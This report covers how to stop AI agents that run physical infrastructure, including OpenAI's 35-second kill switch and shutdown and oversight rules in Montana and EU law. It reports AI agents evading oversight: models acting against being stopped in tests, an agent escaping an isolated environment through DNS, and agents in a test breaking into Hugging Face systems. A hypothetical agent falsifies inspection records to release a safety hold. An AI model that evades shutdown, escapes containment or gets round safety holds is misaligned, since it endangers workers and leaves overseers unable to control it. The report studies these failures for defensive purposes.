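If the layer fails, the design stops all actions. That suits a robot arm, which is usually safe when it stands still, though it may not be if it is holding something heavy over a person. It suits a cooling pump less well, so a plant would need a conventional controller to take over when the layer fails, as the cyber agencies recommend. Sharma and Pursiainen similarly point to an international technical report on AI and safety that includes using non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

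### An inspection hold when an agent runs the pump

Engineer Live's account of Fadhili mentions no conflict between the agents and an inspection hold. CISA and its partners list bypassing safety processes as a risk of AI in plants but describe no case of it. The danger that an AI controller poses to an inspector is therefore inferred from accidents with ordinary automation, such as the one in Ionia, and from software incidents such as the Kiro outage.

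It helps to return to the imaginary cooling pump. Suppose an AI agent runs the pump and the equipment around it, and the inspector has placed a software hold before climbing in. The flow of cooling water drops. An ordinary controller would send its start command, and the hold would block it. An agent trained to keep the process cool may send the same command, but it has others to choose from:

- It can open a valve that lets a second pump push water through the same pipe, which floods the pump with the inspector inside.
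- If it has access to the maintenance records, it can mark the inspection as finished, which releases the hold.
- It can reduce the heat that the process produces, so that the plant needs less cooling.

Only the last of these is safe for the inspector. If the agent's training scored only temperature, it would have no reason to prefer that option, and reducing the heat may lower production. The agent could endanger the inspector without malfunctioning or "wanting" anything, by finding a way to restore cooling that the hold's designers did not think of.

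A proper lockout already covers the second pump, because the inspector has to isolate every source of energy, including water under pressure. Locking only the motor's power switch is a mistake with or without AI. It is more dangerous with an agent, which could open a valve that may have stayed shut through every earlier inspection because no routine program needed to open it.

A software hold would need to cover everything that can reach the inspector, not only the pump. Placing the hold could automatically switch the whole area to the setting for occupied spaces, so that the system that executes commands rejects any that would move water or machinery there. After the Ionia accident, the new program similarly shut down at least three zones whenever a door opened. The agent's account should not be able to edit inspection records, just as a coding agent should not be able to approve its own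 changes.

The agent should also receive the hold as an input so it can plan around the unavailable pump, for instance by reducing the heat early. This makes conflicts rarer, but the protection has to come from the equipment that refuses the command.

The fallback controller needs the same restriction. If the temperature crosses the threshold during the inspection, the plant switches from the agent to conventional control, as the agencies recommend. The conventional controller may still have a start command pending from before the inspection. If the hold existed only in the agent's software, that command would start the pump after the switch.

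## Can a stop order reach everything an AI system has started?

A person who sees an AI agent making a mistake also needs a priority command to halt it. The emergency stop on a saw works because it cuts the power to the part that can injure someone. An AI agent often runs on computers far from the equipment. Halting the agent stops new commands, but pumps, valves and other programs continue to carry out those it has already sent.

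### How OpenAI cuts off a model

OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job using a model on the company's research computers and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, an article in Spanish, describes how OpenAI cuts off a research job's access to its models. Each job gets a number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the program that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room before answering. After a stop order, every engine refuses that job, whichever model it requests. OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, while all of the company's research relies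 on a handful of engine programs. A stop order therefore works even if the job's own code is faulty.

The halt does not depend on the model's cooperation either, which matters because some models have acted against being stopped in tests.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) traces the delay to a cache. Engines receive so many requests that they reuse recent permissions for a short time, so a canceled job can keep running on an old permission. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room itself fails or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again. That suits research, where an unnecessary halt mostly wastes time and money. An engine that never checks permissions would still bypass the system, so OpenAI continually searches for engines started without the check.

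### Who can give the order?

According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a researcher can tell Control Room to end a job. A monitoring system, which is an AI model that reviews another model's actions, can also send the order itself if the problem is serious enough.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because unresolved disagreement then leads to a pause.

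A case in September shows that the decision to stop a system can still take too long. An agent in training exploited weak filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot from a supposedly isolated environment. Diario TI reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it manually two and a half hours later. OpenAI said it was fixing these gaps.

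An agent that sends one command every two seconds can send about 17 more in the 35 seconds after a stop order, but it can send far more before anyone gives the order.

| Delay | Commands sent at one every two seconds |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds from the order to the halt | 17 |
| 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | 900 |
| 2.5 hours, as in September | 4,500 |

Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would therefore help much less than deciding faster. Control Room could have helped in September if the monitor had sent it the order, but it cannot resolve a disagreement about whether to stop.

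The Control Room post does not give the time between detecting a problem and ordering a stop, according to Diario TI. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have ended a job. The August post does not specify which of the three teams decides if they disagree, or who may restart a job after a pause. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

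Control Room covers only research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may be involved in these decisions, but deciding whether a model is ready for release is different from ordering an emergency halt.

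During research, OpenAI keeps frontier training off the live internet, which limits what a runaway job can reach. A model in use by staff or customers can reach many more systems. OpenAI says it can withdraw models from its public service quickly, though Diario TI notes that the company gives no times. The review before each stage would be a good time to test whether a halt still works in the new setting.

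### What keeps running

Charlotte Water, a North Carolina utility, adopted an AI framework that involves its employees, some of whom were worried about the technology. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a guest column by Gleb Tsipursky in Water Online, argues that the framework's next test should be operational.

Even if an operator at a waterworks halts the AI agent and it produces nothing more, some of the work it started earlier may still be under way.

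| What the agent started earlier | What happens if only the agent stops | Where someone has to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| A command at 1:59 to close a valve, which takes three minutes | The valve finishes closing | The valve's controller |
| A pump start scheduled for 11 p.m. | The pump starts that night | The plant's scheduling system |
| A script that adjusts water pressure every 15 minutes | The script keeps adjusting | The server that runs the script |
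| A work order for a contractor to flush a pipe tomorrow | The contractor turns up | A phone call to the contractor |
| A demand forecast that a second agent uses to order chlorine | The second agent orders from an old forecast | The second agent's own controls |

The script is the easiest to miss because it can run without the agent that wrote it, so a check on requests to the model would never catch it. CIOL similarly notes that, with Control Room, a research job's own program may keep running after it has lost access to the model.

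Companies that build agents on OpenAI's models face the same problem. OpenAI's guide for these customers, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. The system can block a conversation, but "a stopped request does not undo earlier actions", and a record that the block succeeded does not confirm that the work has stopped. Some types of request trigger only an alert, and one of OpenAI's interfaces has no such monitoring.

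OpenAI tells customers to stop sending out the agent's actions, keep the records, have a person review any changes, and not retry a blocked task automatically. Programs commonly resend a request that fails, so one could treat the halt as a network fault and give the same task to a new copy of the agent.

Stopping an AI system involves choosing what happens to work already under way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Control Channel* describes three commands in the software this government body uses to test AI models. "Cancel" ends a running task. "Drain" lets work in progress finish but starts nothing new. "Pause" also starts nothing new, can freeze work in progress, and allows the task to resume later.

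Suppose an AI agent issues a command every two seconds, and each command starts a ten-minute job. About 300 jobs will be in progress when a stop order arrives. Letting them finish takes up to ten more minutes, during which a harmful job can do its damage. Canceling them is faster but may leave them half done. Pausing them is risky with physical equipment because conditions may change before the jobs resume. For example, opening a valve may be right at two o'clock but wrong when someone resumes the job at five.

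### The parts of a complete stop

A halt that covers the agent's work as well as the agent has five parts:

1. **Block new actions.** The equipment or service that carries out commands should refuse them, because blocking only the model misses the script and the second agent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes a related point in guidance that Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* summarizes. An emergency control may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models.
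2. **Cancel pending actions.** This requires a list of everything the agent has started. If every task carries the agent's job number, including tasks it hands to other programs, one search can find them all.
3. **Withdraw credentials.** These are the passwords and access keys the agent uses, along with any it has passed on. Some keys keep working until they expire, so short-lived keys are safer.
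4. **Put equipment in a safe state.** Staff need to choose that state for each machine in advance, because there may be no time to discuss it during an emergency.
5. **Confirm that the stop worked.** An independent instrument should show that the pump is still or the valve is shut.

Staff need to block new actions before they cancel the queue. If they cancel first, and canceling takes a minute, the agent can add 30 more commands in the meantime. The system that cancels tasks also needs its own account. If it uses the agent's account, withdrawing the agent's credentials leaves nobody able to clear the queue.

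A stop order cannot recall some actions that an AI system has already started. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. The business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. A plant can delay the most dangerous commands for a minute so that a stop order has time to cancel them, but commands that protect people cannot wait that long.

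In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill that covers most of this list. Staff ask a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, then withdraw its permission halfway through, while a supplier notification and an account update are still queued. Rather than trust a green light on a dashboard, they check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials failed, the delegated tasks ended and the log recorded it all. The article reports no results, but the test is cheap and the likely failures are easy to spot.

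Staff should restart a plant as carefully as they stop it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test got around the restrictions that kept them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused the research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could safely resume. Staff at the waterworks would likewise review the pump schedule and the script separately before turning either back on.

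### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping an agent between two linked steps can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose the waterworks agent is switching from pump A to pump B, and the halt arrives after it has closed pump A's outlet valve but before it has opened pump B's. The town gets no water, and a running pump will overheat as it pushes against a closed valve. The plant's controller could treat the two steps as a unit, so that a halt either completes the switch or reverses it. This would be similar to the controlled halt that the emergency-stop standard allows.

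Leaving everything at its last setting can also be dangerous. Suppose the agent is pumping 300 cubic meters of water an hour into a tank, matching the town's use, when the operator halts it in the evening. The pumps stay at their last speed. Overnight, demand falls to 180 cubic meters an hour, so the tank gains 120 every hour. If it has room for 240 more, it overflows in two hours. A conventional controller or a person has to take over before then.

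If a developer halts a model that 200 utilities use, all of them lose their agent at about the same time. Those that share a maintenance contractor would then all need help on the same night. A utility can avoid some of this disruption by keeping a conventional controller on site that does not depend on the model.

Somani and colleagues warn that waiting is also dangerous, because containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. This is a reason to make stopping safe enough that operators do not hesitate to order it.

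### Running the plant by hand

In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that pumps water to two townships. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. Hammer, in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, reports that the operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. They could do that because the station was simple and somebody still knew how. Hammer also notes that remote control lets a crew of two run a plant that used to need six. At a larger plant, two experienced operators might know what to do but not have time to do it all.

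Skills can fade as well. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument.

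*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Still, it suggests that plant operators who rely on an agent's judgment could lose some of their own.

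The pilot study suggests that operators need to practise more than turning valves by hand. A good exercise would also take away the agent's forecasts and recommendations, and perhaps include one false reading, so that operators have to work out for themselves what the plant is doing. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers regularly rehearse their escalation procedures. Rehearsing the September case might have revealed that the automatic stop did not work and that it was unclear whether to end the run.

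According to Hammer, US federal rules already require pipeline operators to have a rehearsed fallback to manual operation. Cloudflare's drills for emergency access tested whether staff could get to their tools. At a plant with an AI agent, drills also need to measure how long the crew takes to gain control. At the imaginary waterworks, the crew has two hours before the tank overflows. If a drill on a Sunday night takes three hours, the plant needs more people on call, more spare room in the tank or a conventional controller that can take over automatically.

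## What does the law require?

In January 2025, Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov proposed making preparations like these compulsory. His bill applied to "critical infrastructure facilities" that AI controls in whole or in part. Montana law lists 22 categories of such facilities, including power plants, water systems and large factories, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Before the governor signed the bill in April, the legislature dropped the requirement that operators be able to shut the AI down.

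Montana's Right to Compute Act was meant mainly to limit regulation. State and local governments may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing only if the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a "compelling government interest". MultiState calls this strict scrutiny, the hardest test US courts apply to a law.

### Montana's deleted shutdown clause

The original clause is in the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), and the version that passed is in its *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

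| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI | Any machine-learning system that controls all or part of a facility | Only "critical" AI, which makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one |
| Stopping the AI | The operator must be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Harm from a shutdown | The operator must consider disruption when carrying out a full shutdown | No requirement |
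| Risk management policy | Must include a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI | Must be reasonable and consider a recognized framework |
| Timing | The operator tests the policy and reviews it every year | The operator writes the policy after deploying the AI |

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), now section 2-10-205 of state law, requires the operator to write a policy. The frameworks it names include one from NIST, which recommends ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system that misbehaves. But the operator only has to consider the framework, so a policy without a stop command might still comply. The section sets no deadline for writing the policy, and the act contains no penalty for failing to write one. A plan the operator has prepared under federal requirements also counts.

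Writing the policy after deployment is itself a weakness. Suppose the imaginary waterworks installs an AI agent and then asks how to cancel the pump starts the agent has scheduled. If the vendor never built a way to do that, the utility has to pay for a change or live without one. The utility could have required one in the contract before the purchase.

The act may also cover few systems. It does not define "consequential decision", so a court would have to decide whether starting a pump is one. It excludes software that communicates in natural language to answer questions or generate content, if a use policy forbids unlawful content. An operator could argue that this exempts an agent built on a chatbot, although the legislature probably had ordinary chatbots in mind.

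A less visible edit could matter more in the long run. The original bill's examples of a compelling government interest included ensuring that AI-controlled facilities can be shut down and returned to human control. The enacted version replaced this with ensuring that they develop a risk management policy. A Montana county that required a stop switch on AI at its waterworks could still argue that the interest is compelling, because the list is not exhaustive, but under the original wording it could have cited the statute.

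The sponsor, Zolnikov, requested the change, according to the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment. MultiState quotes him telling Pluribus News that most states were going in the wrong direction on AI "because of fear-mongering".

The legislature changed the bill's text but not its short title. In January 2026, Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still listed the signed act as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". This has probably misled people who read only the title. Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025), a technology policy database entry, describes the act by its shutdown provisions and lists it as still under deliberation. A commenter on Hacker News quoted a summary that includes a mandatory shutdown mechanism and yearly risk reviews among the act's provisions, but the legislature had removed both.

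### Have other states copied it?

Other legislatures have taken up the right to compute, but without the shutdown clause. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, has a template called the *Right to Compute Act*. The template has no section on AI-controlled infrastructure, and the risk management policy appears in it only as an example of something a state may have a compelling interest in requiring.

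New Hampshire's House Bill 1124 followed the same pattern, according to ALEC's *Communications and Technology*. Lawmakers sent it to interim study in 2026 rather than passing it, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports similar bills in Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho that failed in committee. A state that adopts ALEC's template would therefore protect computing from regulation without requiring infrastructure operators to have even a policy.

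### Oversight and logs under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its strictest duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and some fall on the deployer, the organization that uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text on the Commission's website, lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

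- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state"

The EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer decides which job that is, whereas the US nuclear rule on emergency departures names a senior operator. The Act requires a second person only when a system identifies someone from a face or other physical trait. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. No such rule covers stopping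 an AI system at a power station, presumably because waiting for a second person could be dangerous.

The stop button applies to the AI system, and the Act does not list work that the system has already handed to other programs. At the waterworks, an agent could halt while its script went on adjusting the water pressure. Such a halt is arguably not "in a safe state", but a provider could answer that the AI system itself is safe and that the plant is the deployer's responsibility.

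Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and let the provider and deployer monitor the system. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months can be too short for an investigation. Federal inspectors arrived at Vanderbilt ten months after the patient's death, when a hospital that kept its logs for only the minimum period would no longer have had them.

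Article 12 does not specify which fields most systems must log. The Act does specify them for remote biometric identification, including the names of the people who verified each match. For other systems, a log can comply without recording who overrode the system or why. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's online forum, argues that Article 14 also implies examining whether a person could have intervened meaningfully in the particular situation. Some of the information needed for this, such as what the screen showed, is lost unless the system records it at the time.

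### Which systems count as high-risk?

The Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) interpret this as covering only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and whose operators a national government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive. The same pump-control software could therefore be high-risk in a large city and unregulated in a small town, even though the pump is equally dangerous to a person inside it.

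The guidelines exclude systems that only optimize performance or cost. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, similarly excludes systems for performance optimization and automation, but a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. This test is wider than the Commission's draft, which covers only systems that perform one of six protective functions.

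| AI system at a designated waterworks | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Stops a pump when it detects dangerous pressure | Yes |
| Detects worn parts that could injure someone if nobody inspects them | Yes |
| Chooses pump speeds to save electricity | No under the draft guidelines, but yes under the amended Act if a malfunction would endanger people |
| Watches only for hackers | No |

The pump-speed controller in the third row is the most important case here because its commands reach the pump all day. Its provider would probably describe it as an efficiency tool. The draft also advises considering whether a backup could prevent the harm, so the provider could point to the plant's ordinary shutdown system. That is a fair argument for overpressure, which the system measures, but not for harm to an inspector inside the pump, whom it usually cannot detect.

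The Commission gives AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center as an example of a high-risk system. That classification suits a building with a carbon dioxide system like the one in Idaho. Article 14 would then give staff the power to override the alarm controller. Whether an override stops the gas depends on how the cylinders are wired, since disabling the alarm panel in Idaho did not stop it.

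### When do the duties begin?

The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The July amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said the main reasons were that the technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place.

If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private water company could therefore buy a controller in 2032 without the kind of stop function Article 14 describes, if the provider sold the first unit in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030.

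This grace period lets operators keep equipment that works. It also gives providers a reason not to redesign an old product, even when a redesign would make it safer.

### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, including their control software. It takes effect on January 20, 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), and replaces a 2006 directive. Many of its rules on stopping and isolating machines carry over from that directive. The rules on learning systems and software records are largely new.

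The EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires an emergency stop on most machines, on much the same terms as the ISO standard. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running. The regulation also gives an ordinary stop command priority over a start command.

Under the regulation, the operating mode that a person selects also overrides all others except the emergency stop. If the imaginary cooling pump had a maintenance mode, an emergency start that arrived as part of the automatic mode would have no effect while maintenance was selected. ASME made a similar choice for elevators.

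For work with a guard open, the selected mode must disable the other modes and allow hazardous movement only while someone holds a control. It must also reduce the risk, prevent hazards "from linked sequences", and keep the machine's sensors from triggering movement. If a machine cannot meet all these conditions, the manufacturer must provide other protection that makes the area safe. The robot that killed Wanda Holbrook moved because a sensor indicated that a fixture in the next zone was empty. It would probably have stayed still if the line had met these conditions across all its zones.

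Extra rules apply to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", meaning those that change through learning. These systems may not make a machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. This requires more than a stop button, because a machine that has learned dangerous behaviour still has it after being stopped.

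According to a European Parliament summary, the regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories of product, including certain safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behavior.

On records, the machine must "collect evidence of a legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software". Three details determine how useful this is:

- **Safety software.** The log of interventions and of the versions uploaded after the sale must cover five years from each upload. If a faulty program runs unchanged for six years before it injures somebody, the required period has already ended.
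- **Learning systems.** Data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year.
- **Purpose.** Both records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. The text does not provide for the plant's own audits or for an injured worker's lawsuit.

The plant in Ionia changed the program within hours of the accident. A five-year record would have shown which version was running and when someone replaced it.

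Rules for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, allow a remote supervisor only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices work. These conditions make sense for a start command. Read literally, they would also block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when a supervisor might most want one. Another rule partly makes up for this by barring the machine from operating while the supervisory function is inactive.

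### AI rules for machines move to a different law

Under the rules in place until July 2026, a machine with an AI safety component would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus removed most of that overlap. The Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on oversight and logs, into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028.

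Manufacturers gain a single set of rules. EUROGIP, a French organization that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the Commission's additions. Its own rules on emergency stops and learning systems will apply during that time, but manufacturers will not yet have to teach overseers about automation bias or give them a way to override an AI safety component's output.

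### Override, log and inspection compared

| | Montana's act | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may override? | No rule | Competent people whom the deployer assigns | Anyone who can reach the emergency stop; a remote supervisor within limits |
| What must the log contain? | No log | Events that help identify risks and monitor the system | Interventions in software, versions of safety software, and safety decisions of learning systems |
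| Is a physical inspection safe from a software command? | No rule | No specific rule | Partly, through lockable isolators and limits on starting |

Only the Machinery Regulation deals directly with the inspector. It requires machines to have isolators that disconnect them from every energy source, and these must be lockable if reconnection could endanger someone. From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure nobody is in danger, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is in danger. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get out or prevent the start.

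That last option is weak protection for somebody deep inside a pump. A machine in automatic mode may also start without any human action if this creates no hazardous situation. The lockable isolator gives stronger protection, but the regulation governs only how manufacturers build machines. Employers' duties come from a separate EU directive on work equipment.

The US federal lockout rule still protects most maintenance workers at private companies, despite Montana's omission. The omission matters more for the review of commands, because nothing in section 2-10-205 stops an AI agent from carrying out a command before anyone has looked at it.

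The AI Act could endanger an inspector. Suppose a high-risk AI system at a waterworks uses a camera to block the pump from starting whenever it detects a person inside. Article 14 requires the provider to let overseers override that output. An operator in a distant control room, worried about the town's water, could conclude that the camera is wrong and start the pump. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow a safer design, such as an override that works only with a key the inspector carries, but the Act does not require one.

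None of the three laws requires recording all the fields that would have made the override at Vanderbilt easy to spot. A log that complies with the AI Act could show that someone overrode the system at 2:59 p.m. but omit the reason. The Machinery Regulation's records cover software changes, so an ordinary start command might not appear in them.

### Should the duty be general or specific?

The best argument for a general duty is that facilities differ too much for one rule. A legal deadline of ten minutes for every operator to return to human control would be far too long for a chemical reactor and needlessly strict for a water tank that takes two hours to overflow.

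A forced shutdown can also do harm, especially at a waterworks with few trained staff. Detailed rules are expensive too. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026) supports the bill partly because it would make lawmakers weigh the compliance burden of heavy-handed proposals. The European delay shows that a specific duty may also have to wait years for the standards that explain how to meet it.

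These arguments are weaker against Montana's original clause, which was fairly general. It required operators to be able to carry out a shutdown within a "reasonable" time and to consider the disruption when they did, but it did not order any shutdown. The deleted fallback plan would have made a shutdown less harmful, because the facility could have kept running without the AI. The cyber agencies recommend a similar fallback in their voluntary guidance.

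A specific duty is also easier to check. An inspector can time a crew to see whether it can take over from an AI agent within an hour, but deciding whether a policy is "reasonable" takes a lawyer and perhaps a trial. At Illiopolis, a team of analysts foresaw the accident in 1999 but judged the existing procedures sufficient. Their analysis would probably have satisfied a general duty to manage risk, but it would not have satisfied a rule requiring a lock on the air hose.

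Specific legal duties help small buyers in particular. A town with two operators has little influence over the company that sells it an AI agent. If the law requires every buyer to have a tested stop command, vendors have to build one, and the cost spreads over all their customers.

A legislature could combine the two by requiring each operator to calculate how long its facility can safely run after the AI stops, then demonstrate every year that the crew or a conventional controller can take over within that time. The requirement would be the same for every operator, but the time limit would depend on the plant. If a plant's reaction is too fast for any crew to take over in time, the operator would need an automatic fallback.

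Rules that protect the inspector need less adjustment from one sector to another. A rule that no program may release a hold that a person has placed on a machine would make sense for a pump, an elevator or a robot line. It would need an exception, like the one in the lockout rule, for holds that somebody forgot to remove.
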